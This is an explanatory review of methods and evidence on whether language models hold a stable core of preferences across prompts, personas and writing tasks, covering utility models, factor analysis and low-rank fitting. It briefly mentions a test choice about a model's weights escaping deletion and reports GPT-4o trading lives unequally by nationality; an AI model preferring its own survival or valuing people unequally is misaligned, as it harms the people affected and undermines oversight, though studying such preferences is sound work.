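# Do language models have a stable core of preferences across contexts? Latent-factor methods and their evidence

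## What would it mean for a model to have the same preferences in every context?

Large language models are programs that continue text, and their developers usually train them further to behave as helpful chat assistants. When a prompt requires a model to choose between two options, the model often makes the same choice if asked again. Researchers collect hundreds of thousands of these choices and combine them into a preference ranking. They can repeat this with other wordings, characters, languages and jobs, then use statistics to look for a preference core, which is a component that all the rankings share.

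A typical prompt in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two outcomes and allows the model to reply only "A" or "B". In one, the weights of OpenAI's model (the numbers that make up the trained program) escape permanent deletion. In the other, the model being asked saves a child from a terminal illness. Researchers can change the context by telling the model to answer as a villain, translating the question into Arabic or Korean, or placing the choice inside a writing task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) uses writing tasks for choices of the same type. The model is writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and has to settle on A or B to complete it.

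A context is everything around a question that can change while the options stay the same. The bare question, with no persona or writing task added, is also a context, and it is a poor candidate for a neutral baseline. With no persona in the prompt, a model presents the character that its later training made the default, which Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) call the Assistant in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. When Trhlik and colleagues compared the bare question with their four writing tasks, the rankings from the bare question were the second most divergent of the five, after those from the Reddit post.

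### Preference as a pattern in choices

A model prefers one option to another in a given context if it picks the first more often than the second there. This definition concerns only behaviour. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological measurement to language models, treats values and traits as regular patterns in output and makes no claim about experience. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) similarly treats the choices as if preference orderings had generated them, whatever the actual mechanism.

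A definition this thin includes some odd cases. Chawla and colleagues apply the same statistical model to which joke is funnier and to which city has more inhabitants. Both sets of scores have the same form, but the second reflects the language model's knowledge about cities. In their data on moral dilemmas, the model chooses whom a runaway car should sacrifice, so a higher score means the model is less likely to spare that person. The scores describe a tendency to pick an option in answer to a particular question, and whether that tendency is a preference depends on the question.

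### From choices to utilities

A utility is a number assigned to each option so that the differences between numbers predict how often the model picks one option over another. To estimate utilities, researchers show the model many pairs of options, several times each. They present each pair in both orders because models tend to favour options in a particular position. They then count how often the model picks each option and find the utilities that make those counts most probable.

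The simplest formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ as

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two utilities and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model instead. Here the utility of an option varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu_i$, with its own noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the option with the higher value on that occasion wins:

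$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma_i$ is a standard deviation, unrelated to the logistic function $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. The separate variances allow for options about which the language model answers erratically. Bradley–Terry doesn't, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every option.

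The zero point is arbitrary in both models, because adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The unit is also arbitrary. Doubling every mean and standard deviation in the Thurstonian formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, while Bradley–Terry fixes the unit by convention, through the steepness of its curve. Comparing utilities between contexts therefore requires fixing the scale first. Chawla and colleagues constrain the scores to sum to zero. Trhlik and colleagues include an outcome called "no change" and set its utility to 0 in every context. The choice of zero affects any claim that one outcome is worth three times another, because moving the zero changes the ratio.

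### Repeatability, coherence and invariance

Three different properties go by the name of stable preferences.

Repeatability is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same context. Models do not always meet even this low standard. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries, the models gave the same answer in about 80% of trials after the two options swapped places.

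Coherence means that one ordering explains the choices within a context. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ordering fits. Most earlier work treated such cycles as noise around a single ordering, but Chawla and colleagues attribute part of the cycling to a mixture of several orderings. The usual test is to fit utilities to the choices on some pairs and predict the choices on the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 0.944 on that test over seven models and four subject areas, with a minimum of 0.889. These accuracies are high, but they are for new pairs in the same setting used to fit the utilities.

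In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) consider this kind of fit too easy to achieve. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from weakest to strongest, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. The rate at which a model picks the statement should never fall as the statement improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6% with reasoning on. The test is strict, because each rate is based on 20 answers and one stray answer can make it fall. Even so, a model's preferences can evidently fit a utility function well on a fixed list of options and still be very inconsistent over similar options that aren't on the list.

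Repeatability and coherence are different properties, and neither implies the other. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time is perfectly repeatable, but its choices cannot be put in order. If a model instead picks A over B in 60% of trials, its choices are barely repeatable, yet a Bradley–Terry model can fit that rate exactly, with a utility difference of about 0.41.

A model's preferences are invariant if its utilities from different contexts agree, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero and unit. Neither of the other properties implies invariance. Suppose a model faces three tasks: A is to comfort someone, B is to sort a list, and C is to write an insult.

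| Context | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | P(A over B) | P(B over C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Villain persona | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Within each row, the choices follow one ordering perfectly, so that ordering would predict held-out pairs very well. But the two rows have exactly opposite orderings, so an analyst who pooled them would find a choice rate of 0.5 for every pair and conclude that the model is indifferent.

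Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks, once as the default Assistant and once under an "evil" persona. The two sets of utilities correlated at −0.146. This is closer to no relation than to a reversal, but it rules out this persona merely adding noise to the Assistant's preferences.

### The core as an equation

A preference core is the part of a model's utilities that is the same in every context studied, up to scale. In symbols:

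$$u_{ic} = a_c + \lambda_c\, g_i + s_{ic} + e_{ic}$$

On the left stands the utility of option $i$ in context $c$, as estimated from choices.

- $g_i$ is the value of option $i$ in the core. It carries no subscript for context, and that absence is the whole claim. Nobody observes $g$ directly; it is a latent factor, a variable that one infers from the way the observed utilities vary together.
- $\lambda_c$ is the loading of context $c$, the strength with which utilities in that context depend on the core.
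- $a_c$ is a constant for the context. It shifts all options equally and drops out of every comparison between two of them.
- $s_{ic}$ is what the context does to one option in particular, and would do again if someone repeated the measurement. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Reddit posts for Trhlik and colleagues, for example, outcomes that involve debt rose in its ranking.
- $e_{ic}$ is estimation error from having only so many choices to go on. More trials shrink it, and they do nothing to $s_{ic}$. To tell the two apart, one has to measure the same context more than once.

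If a context makes a model answer more randomly, all differences between utilities shrink in proportion and the loading $\lambda_c$ falls, but the ranking stays the same. A low loading alone therefore doesn't indicate different values. The sign of the loading matters far more. The villain in the table fits the equation perfectly, with $\lambda = 1$ for the Assistant, $\lambda = -1$ for the villain and no context-specific part. Factor analysis would attribute all the variation to one factor, even though the model's preferences in the two contexts are opposite. A shared factor is a core only if all its loadings are positive.

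The equation is consistent with both a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that the loadings are about equal and $s$ is small, so the utilities from the plain question are close to those in nearly every other context. The weak claim is only that some shared $g$ has positive loadings, and $s$ can be any size. The two can differ a lot in practice. If $g$ has a variance of 1, all loadings are 1, there is no estimation error and the context-specific parts are independent of each other, then utilities from two contexts correlate at 0.91 when $s$ has a variance of 0.1, at 0.5 when the variance is 1, and at 0.25 when it is 3. A core exists in all three cases, but in the last one it accounts for a quarter of the variation.

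The answer also depends on which options are on the list. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes that range from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar, and the rankings from different writing tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes had a statistically significant change in rank between at least two contexts. Extreme options widen the range of $g$, which makes the core look large. Outcomes of similar weight, such as lives saved in different regions, have closer values of $g$, so the same $s$ can reorder them.

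### Sameness within a model and between models

A within-model factor is shared across a single model's contexts, whereas a between-model factor describes how models differ from one another. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two kinds of stability with two questions from psychology. The first, "Does Jack always value tradition more than benevolence?", concerns only Jack, and the second, "Does Jack always value tradition more than Jane does?", concerns his place in a population.

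They gave models a questionnaire about values after short conversations on unrelated topics such as chess or poetry. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, ranked its own values similarly across conversations when it played no persona, with a correlation of 0.84. When it played 60 Tolkien characters in turn, the ranking of the characters on a given value was less stable, with a correlation of 0.43. The "population" here is a set of personas played by one model, and the two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap between them proves little. The models are also old, and the newer ones that Trhlik and colleagues tested keep their broad ordering better, though this was measured with a different instrument.

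Evidence for a factor shared across models is not evidence for a factor shared across one model's contexts, or the reverse. Suppose one model ranks A above B above C in every context, and another ranks C above B above A in every context. Each has a perfectly stable core, but they disagree about every pair of options. Now suppose both models rank A above B above C when asked plainly and reverse that order under a villain persona. Neither has a core, even though they agree completely in each context.

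Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and inferred a shared factor, which they attribute to overlapping training data. But the second imaginary pair would also resemble each other under one kind of prompt. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models in the questionnaire scores. This between-model factor would be just as clear if all 50 models changed their answers completely under another prompt.

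A factor that captures differences between models may also reflect something other than preferences. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports that differences between models on a standard personality inventory come mostly from a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of an item's content. *Machine individuality* (2026) separates such general tendencies from particular models' reactions to particular words, and attributes 16.9% of the variance on average to those reactions.

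### Measurements that become properties

Reports of a model's preferences often leave out the setting in which they were measured. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fits Thurstonian utilities to 10,296 pairs of scenarios, with ten queries for each pair. This provides considerable evidence about whether a model's choices are repeatable and coherent, but not about whether the same utilities would describe its choices while it drafts a lesson plan. The word "Think" in the title implies that they would.

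Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they presented this as part of the model's value system. Trhlik and colleagues later computed exchange rates, as ratios of utilities, for five other models in each of the study's five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates exaggerates the spread, and the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. That is still large enough that an exchange rate should be reported with the writing task used to measure it.

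Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust an agent whose behaviour in one case gives no clue to its behaviour in the next. Developers and auditors test a model in only a few of the settings where it will be used, so they rely on those tests to predict what it will do elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such tests can be only a partial guide. Preferences inferred from standard elicitation tasks did not consistently account for how the same language models played strategic games, but behavioural models fitted to one game had some predictive value in others. These results fit poorly with the strong claim but are compatible with the weak one.

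## How is a shared preference factor estimated?

The simplest way to estimate $g_i$, the value of an option in the core, has two stages. Researchers first fit utilities to the choices in each context separately, then run a factor analysis on the utilities from all the contexts to estimate what they share.

### Collecting choices and fitting utilities

The size of the core an analyst finds largely depends on which contexts are compared. Mazeika and colleagues correlated GPT-4o's utilities across seven languages and several wordings and found them very similar. They also had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. An analyst who compared only translations would therefore find a very large core, but could find a much smaller one by comparing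 only politicians.

Trhlik and colleagues chose contexts between these extremes. Their writing tasks differ in formality, audience and point of view, without instructing the model to be someone else. Each prompt names the task in one line before the question and includes another line after the options instructing the model to reason within that task. The model can then reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing A or B.

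The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outcomes. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs. Trhlik and colleagues gave each model every pair ten times in each order in all five contexts, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of the pairs. They fitted utilities to a random set of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, refitting each time.

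Presenting each pair in both orders matters even more for a factor analysis than for a single ranking. If a model tends to choose the first option in every context, and one outcome always comes first, that outcome's estimated utility rises in every context. A factor analysis cannot distinguish this rise from a real shared preference. Averaging over the two orders cancels the bias.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model's lean toward one answer letter is also informative. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option carried that letter. It took the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car when it was 1,000 dollars. Consistently answering "A" therefore seems to express indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into the 50–50 split that indifference should produce. In a wide range of models, utilities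 fitted to the averaged choices also predicted held-out choices better. Trhlik and colleagues still found order effects in newer models.

The analyst now fits a Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry model to the choices from each context. A context can be set by further training instead of by the prompt. Gilg and colleagues also fitted utilities on a sample of 1,000 tasks for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to take on other characters. Utilities from such versions could go into the same analysis, but each version has its own weights, so the result would not strictly be a within-model factor.

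### Options as rows, contexts as columns

The fitted utilities go into a table with one row for each option and one column for each context. Which way round the table stands might look like bookkeeping, but it determines whether a core can appear at all. Suppose that a model has a perfect core, with the same utilities under three personas:

| Option | Default Assistant | Pirate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
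| Comfort someone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sort a list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write an insult | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Factor analysis identifies columns that rise and fall together across rows. Here, every correlation among the three columns is 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variance.

Transposing the table makes the personas rows and the options columns. Each column then contains the same number three times. With no variance, it can't correlate with anything and drops out, so the analysis can't detect the core even though the personas share it perfectly. In practice, small estimation errors would make the three numbers differ slightly. Standardising the columns would then magnify those errors, and the analysis would describe only noise.

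The sideways table is the normal one in psychology, where respondents are rows and questionnaire items are columns. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data*, write the factor model for such a table as

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \Lambda \mathbf{z}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds all the answers of respondent $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average answer to each item, $\Lambda$ the loadings, $\mathbf{z}_i$ the respondent's positions on the factors and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ the remainder. Whatever all respondents have in common sits in $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the factors describe only departures from it.

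*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout to study ability, with 60 language models as rows and 44 benchmark tasks as columns. This layout suits the paper's question of how models differ, and any factor it yields describes differences between models.

### From utilities to a factor

With one column per context, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the constant $a_c$ and the arbitrary unit, so the contexts can be compared.

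Standardising can also remove a real difference between contexts. As Trhlik and colleagues point out, it re-centres each context on its own mean, which may itself have moved. If writing a Reddit post raised the utility of every outcome except "no change" by the same amount, the standardised columns would hardly differ, but every exchange rate measured from "no change" would. They therefore fixed "no change" at zero instead. A factor analysis cannot avoid this loss, because correlations ignore means and units. A core estimated this way describes the order of the options and their relative spacing, but it does not determine exchange rates.

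The one-factor model makes a simple prediction about the correlations. If two contexts have nothing in common except the core, the correlation between their utilities is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{cd} = \lambda_c \lambda_d$$

After standardisation, a loading is also the correlation between a context's utilities and the core. Its square is the share of the variance in that context that comes from the core. The remaining $1 - \lambda_c^2$ is unique variance, which combines the context's own effects on particular options ($s_{ic}$) with estimation error ($e_{ic}$).

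Maimon and colleagues estimate the loadings with principal axis factoring, which minimizes the squared differences between the predicted and observed correlations. Armanetti and colleagues use maximum likelihood. With two or more factors, one can rotate the solution into different factors that fit equally well. With a single factor, one can only flip the sign of all the loadings.

### A worked example with three contexts

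Suppose an analyst has utilities from three contexts. The first and second correlate at 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. The model gives three equations:

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 0.72 \qquad \lambda_1\lambda_3 = 0.63 \qquad \lambda_2\lambda_3 = 0.56$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $\lambda_1^2 = 0.81$, so $\lambda_1 = 0.9$. The other loadings are 0.8 and 0.7. The core accounts for 81% of the variance in the first context, 64% in the second and 49% in the third, or about 65% on average.

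Many analysts would run a principal component analysis on the same numbers. This method finds the weighted sum of the columns with the largest variance. Its first component accounts for about 76% of the variance, 11 percentage points more than the factor does.

The gap comes from the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Principal component analysis leaves each diagonal entry at 1, which is a context's total variance, including its unique effects and noise. The largest eigenvalue (the variance of the first component) is then 2.28, and dividing by three gives 76%. Factor analysis replaces the ones with each context's shared variance: 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. This lowers the largest eigenvalue to 1.94, and dividing by three gives 65%.

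The component's loadings are inflated in the same way. They are about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, and the product of the last two is 0.73, well above the actual correlation of 0.56 between those two contexts. Maimon and colleagues preferred factor analysis for the related reason that one column with a lot of variance of its own can dominate a component analysis.

How much this matters depends on the number of contexts. If $C$ contexts all correlate at $r$, the first component accounts for

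$$r + \frac{1-r}{C}$$

of the variance, while the factor accounts for $r$. Three contexts with no relation to each other at all would still give a first component of 33%. With 20 contexts that correlate at 0.65, the component accounts for 66.75%, and the choice of method hardly matters. Studies of language models often have only a handful of contexts, so anyone who quotes a share of variance should name the method behind it.

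More seriously, the example uses three correlations to estimate three loadings, which leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model. The loadings reproduce the correlations exactly, and they would do the same for almost any other three positive correlations, whether or not a core exists. The only possible warning is an impossible loading. For example, if one context correlated at 0.8 with each of the other two, and those two correlated at 0.5 with each other, the first context's loading would be 1.13, but a loading here is a correlation and can't exceed 1.

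With a fourth context, there are six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two degrees of freedom, so the model can be tested. For instance, if the model holds, $r_{12}r_{34}$ must equal $r_{13}r_{24}$, because both are the product of all four loadings.

What remains is to give each option a score on the core. Maimon and colleagues and Armanetti and colleagues both use the regression formula, which for one factor is

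$$\hat g_i = \boldsymbol{\lambda}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{z}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ now holds the option's standardised utilities, $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ holds the loadings, and $R$ is the correlation matrix. In the example, the weights for the three contexts are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17. The first context has the largest weight because it has the least unique variance. An option with standardised utilities of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5 has a plain average of 0.67 but a core score of about 1.08.

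These scores are still estimates. Even if the one-factor model is exactly right, they correlate with the true core at only about 0.94.

### Choosing the number of factors

A correlation matrix always has a largest eigenvalue, even when the data are pure noise. Parallel analysis estimates how large an eigenvalue chance alone would produce. The analyst shuffles the utilities among the options, separately for each context, so that any remaining correlation between contexts is accidental. The analyst then computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the shuffled data and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. A factor stays in the model if its eigenvalue in the real data is larger than, say, 95% of the eigenvalues of the same rank in the shuffled data.

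Kaiser's rule, which is older and cruder, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. In a random table with 50 options and five contexts, the two largest eigenvalues are typically about 1.4 and 1.2, so the rule would keep two factors even though the data have no real ones. Maimon and colleagues used this rule together with a threshold of 85% of the variance and kept eight factors. In random data of the same shape as theirs, 60 rows by 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue would be above 3, so parallel analysis might have kept fewer than eight. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

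Parallel analysis can miss a second factor when the shared core is strong. Suppose five contexts all correlate at 0.96, the average that Trhlik and colleagues found between their rankings. The first eigenvalue is then 4.84. Since the five eigenvalues must sum to 5, the other four total only 0.16, and none can reach the 1.2 that noise produces. The method would keep one factor no matter how systematic the remaining differences were. A better test for a second factor is to simulate data from the fitted one-factor model and compare the observed second eigenvalue with the simulated ones.

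Shuffling also treats the options as independent of each other, which they rarely are. Trhlik and colleagues' list, for example, repeats one averted death across seven regions and includes gains and debts in several amounts. Fifty rows of such related options contain less information than 50 rows of unrelated ones. The shuffled tables therefore understate what chance can produce, which makes the test too lenient.

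### Fitting the choices directly

The two-stage procedure discards information about how many choices each utility rests on, so the second stage gives a utility based on 20 choices the same weight as one based on 500. Also, if an option loses every comparison in some context, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry utility there is minus infinity. The software will stop at some large negative number, which can distort the whole column of the utility table.

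The alternative is to fit the shared structure to the choices in a single step:

$$P(i \text{ over } j \text{ in } c) = \sigma(X_{ic} - X_{jc})$$

$X$ is again a table of options by contexts, but here the analyst estimates all its columns together and requires the table to have low rank. The rank is the number of separate patterns needed to build all the columns. In a table of rank one, every column is a multiple of the same pattern, so $X_{ic} = \lambda_c g_i$, which is the core equation without its context-specific part.

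Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, developed a method of this type for recommendation systems, in which each user has compared only a few items. For language models, contexts take the place of users and options take the place of items. Finding the best table of a given rank is computationally intractable in general, so they proposed two alternatives. The first limits the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the sizes of its separate patterns, instead of limiting its rank. The second writes the table as a product of loadings and option scores. It solves for the loadings with the option scores held fixed, then for the option scores with the loadings held fixed, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The second method is much faster on large data but may not reach the best solution.

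Pooling contexts reduces the number of choices needed from each one. For $d_1$ contexts, $d_2$ options and a table of rank $r$, Park and colleagues show that each context needs about $r(1 + d_2/d_1)$ comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting each context on its own would take about $r d_2$. With rank one, 50 options and 100 contexts, the requirement falls from around 50 comparisons per context to between one and two. With five contexts it falls only from 50 to 11, and the logarithmic factors cancel nearly all of that difference. These are rates of growth with unknown constants, so they aren't suitable for planning an experiment, but they do indicate that pooling helps when there are many contexts and few choices in each. It would save little data in an experiment like that of Trhlik and colleagues, which has 24,500 choices per context.

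Pooling also makes the extreme utilities less extreme. If an option never wins in one context, its results in other contexts help to estimate its utility there. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014), which analyses a similar model, assumes a limit on how large any single entry of the table can be. This assumption is harmless for most options but fits badly if a persona has one overriding obsession.

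The rank-one model is stricter because it has no term for $s_{ic}$. When a context changes the utility of one particular option, the fit has to treat the change as noise or distort the core. An analyst can add a context-specific term and penalise its size, but the estimated size of the core then depends on the strength of the penalty. The two-stage procedure avoids this restriction by letting each context have its own variance. It also lets readers inspect the utilities before a factor is fitted to them, so it is the more transparent choice when data are plentiful.

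### Low rank in a model's raw output

In separate work, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found low rank in language models on a much larger scale, a result that could be mistaken for support for a preference core. Their paper, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, examines logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token, in five small open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They drew about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia and other text collections, attached every continuation to every prompt, and recorded the logits of the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuation. The resulting matrix has one row for each prompt and around half a million columns.

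The singular values of this matrix follow a power law: the $i$-th is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above 0.5 for most of the trained models. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough to reach any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix. The exponent was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b. The models therefore acquire the low rank in training, and it appears early.

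"Low" rank here means low relative to a matrix with 10,000 rows. Golowich and colleagues tried approximations of rank 5 to 500, and the error kept shrinking as the rank rose. If OLMo-7b's power law held exactly from the first singular value onwards, the first pattern would account for about 14% of the matrix's total squared size, and the first 500 for about three quarters. The first pattern's actual share may well be larger, because the fit leaves out the largest singular value. They also plotted a rank-one baseline in which the prompt has no effect, and it did worse than the higher-rank approximations. This baseline isn't the best possible rank-one approximation, so its result doesn't show how well one pattern could do.

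Low rank also doesn't require the rows to have anything in common. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that when the property holds exactly, every prompt's row is a weighted sum of the rows of a small set of basis prompts. Two prompts can use entirely different basis prompts. Likewise, if a model follows one preference ordering in half of its contexts and an unrelated one in the other half, the table of utilities has rank two and no core. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) gives the general version, in which a mixture of $r$ orderings is a special case of a choice model of rank $r$. Even rank one doesn't guarantee a core, because loadings can be negative, as the villain's was.

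The logit matrix does have one formal link to choices. If the context comes first, the question follows, and the model answers with a single token, the log-odds of "A" against "B" are the difference between two columns of a logit matrix. Subtracting columns cannot raise the rank, so a model whose logit matrix had rank 100 could never show more than 100 independent patterns of choice, however many contexts one tried. But a table with five contexts already has a rank of at most five, so the limit is not evidence about whether one of those patterns dominates.

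The structure is also not specific to preferences. When Golowich and colleagues scrambled the continuations into nonsense, many of the relations between prompts remained. Patterns that persist in random strings of tokens may reflect topic, style or grammar. Testing whether any of these patterns is a preference core would require building the smaller table of options and contexts from the model's actual choices.

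## How much of the variation does a shared factor explain?

If all pairs of contexts correlate at $r$, a single factor explains a share $r$ of the variance. Most experiments report only correlations between contexts, but a reader can use them to estimate the size of a core. Published correlations range from almost 1 to below 0, and much of that spread comes from the researchers' choice of contexts and options.

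### Changes of wording, language and format

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest case for a large core. In February 2025 they published fitted utilities over 500 outcomes for 23 models. The utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

These results concern a single context. The agreement across languages and wordings comes from separate checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Those checks also changed the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and spelling, relabelled the options (as "Red" and "Blue", for instance), and placed the question after a log of software engineering work. The utilities correlated strongly in every comparison.

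Only the software log involves a job, and the job has nothing to do with the question. The prompt contains a bug report, some code and a patch, followed by a choice between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tracked the utilities of seven outcomes through ten stages of such logs and found that they hardly drifted. Unrelated text evidently doesn't disturb these preferences much, but this test doesn't show what happens when the choice is part of the job.

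They also compared the correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, which is an easy baseline to beat. Random utilities correlate at about zero, and the outcomes range from an asteroid striking the Earth to the gift of a kayak, so a model could beat the baseline just by ranking disasters below gifts.

Agreement looked weaker when the format changed more. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. The largest models gave that option in somewhat more than 60% of questions. Picking the exact top option is a stricter test than correlating two whole lists, so this figure can't be compared directly with the correlations.

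Later work supports the finding about wording from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compare countries on traits such as "better vibes" or "more democratic", and tested whether its choices differed between settings. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, made a significant difference in 8 of 150, compared with about 7.5 expected by chance. Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60.

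### Random demographic personas

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, one questionnaire about moral foundations and another about values. Each model answered both as 200 different people, whose age, sex, income, occupation, religion, country and other attributes were drawn at random. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on the same one of six response options.

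They then repeated this with three separate sets of 200 personas. For every model and both questionnaires, the results from different sets correlated at about 0.99 or more. They concluded that the pattern comes from the models rather than the choice of personas.

The 0.99 is easy to misread as agreement between one persona and another. It compares whole sets, and averaging over 200 personas cancels most of what is particular to each. If two single personas correlate at $r$ on average, the averages of two sets of $n$ personas correlate at

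$$r_{\text{sets}} = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $n = 200$, single personas need to correlate at only 0.33 for the sets to correlate at 0.99. On the moral questionnaire, the seven models' set correlations range from 0.989 to 0.997, which correspond to single-persona correlations of 0.31 to 0.62. These estimates are rough, because the formula assumes that the persona-specific parts are independent and counts random answering as disagreement, but they are well below 0.99.

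For each moral dimension, Lee and colleagues also measured how concentrated a model's answers were across personas. Their inertia index is 0 if a model uses all six response options equally often across personas, and 1 if it always gives the same answer. It averaged 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. A persona's religion had a large effect on answers to the values questionnaire in the three models for which they could trace it. The average score for tradition was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians.

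A high inertia index doesn't by itself indicate a preference core, which requires stable differences between items. A model that answered "mostly like me" to every item under every persona would have perfect inertia, but it would rate every item the same, so there would be no variation for a factor to explain.

Some of those differences depended on the order of the questions. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the moral questionnaire's items, the results correlated with the original ones at 0.77. The five published dimension scores correlated at only about 0.49, and fairness moved from below the model's average to slightly above it. An analyst who treated item order as another context would therefore find a smaller core than one who varied only the personas.

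### The same choice in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, which would suggest that a core accounts for about 96% of the variance. Yet the researchers argue that context-free preferences don't exist, and they present quantitative evidence for this.

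An outcome moved by 2.5 places on average between two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues tested every combination of model, outcome and pair of contexts, and found that the outcome's rank changed significantly in 21.9% of them. The 60.8% figure is higher because it counts every outcome that changed significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. If an outcome is out of place in only one of the five contexts, its rank differs in the four pairs that include that context. If each of the 60.8% were out of place in exactly one context, 24.3% of all combinations would therefore show a change, which is close to the observed 21.9%. The results look roughly like a stable ranking with a different handful of outcomes displaced in each context, though other patterns could produce the same totals.

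The displacements are partly systematic. In the experiment with countries, all five models moved towards the Global South when they wrote a video script and towards the Global North when they answered the bare question. In the experiment with outcomes, pairs of contexts that included the Reddit post produced rank changes 39% larger than other pairs. These patterns also held when the models answered with a single token instead of reasoning first. However, a model that writes a Reddit post might choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose, and Trhlik and colleagues do not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

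The correlations within each type of outcome are lower than the overall figure:

| Type of outcome | Average correlation between contexts | Lowest correlation for any model and pair of contexts | Significant rank changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.42 (Qwen3-30B-MoE) | 24% |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.70 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 34% |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 20% |
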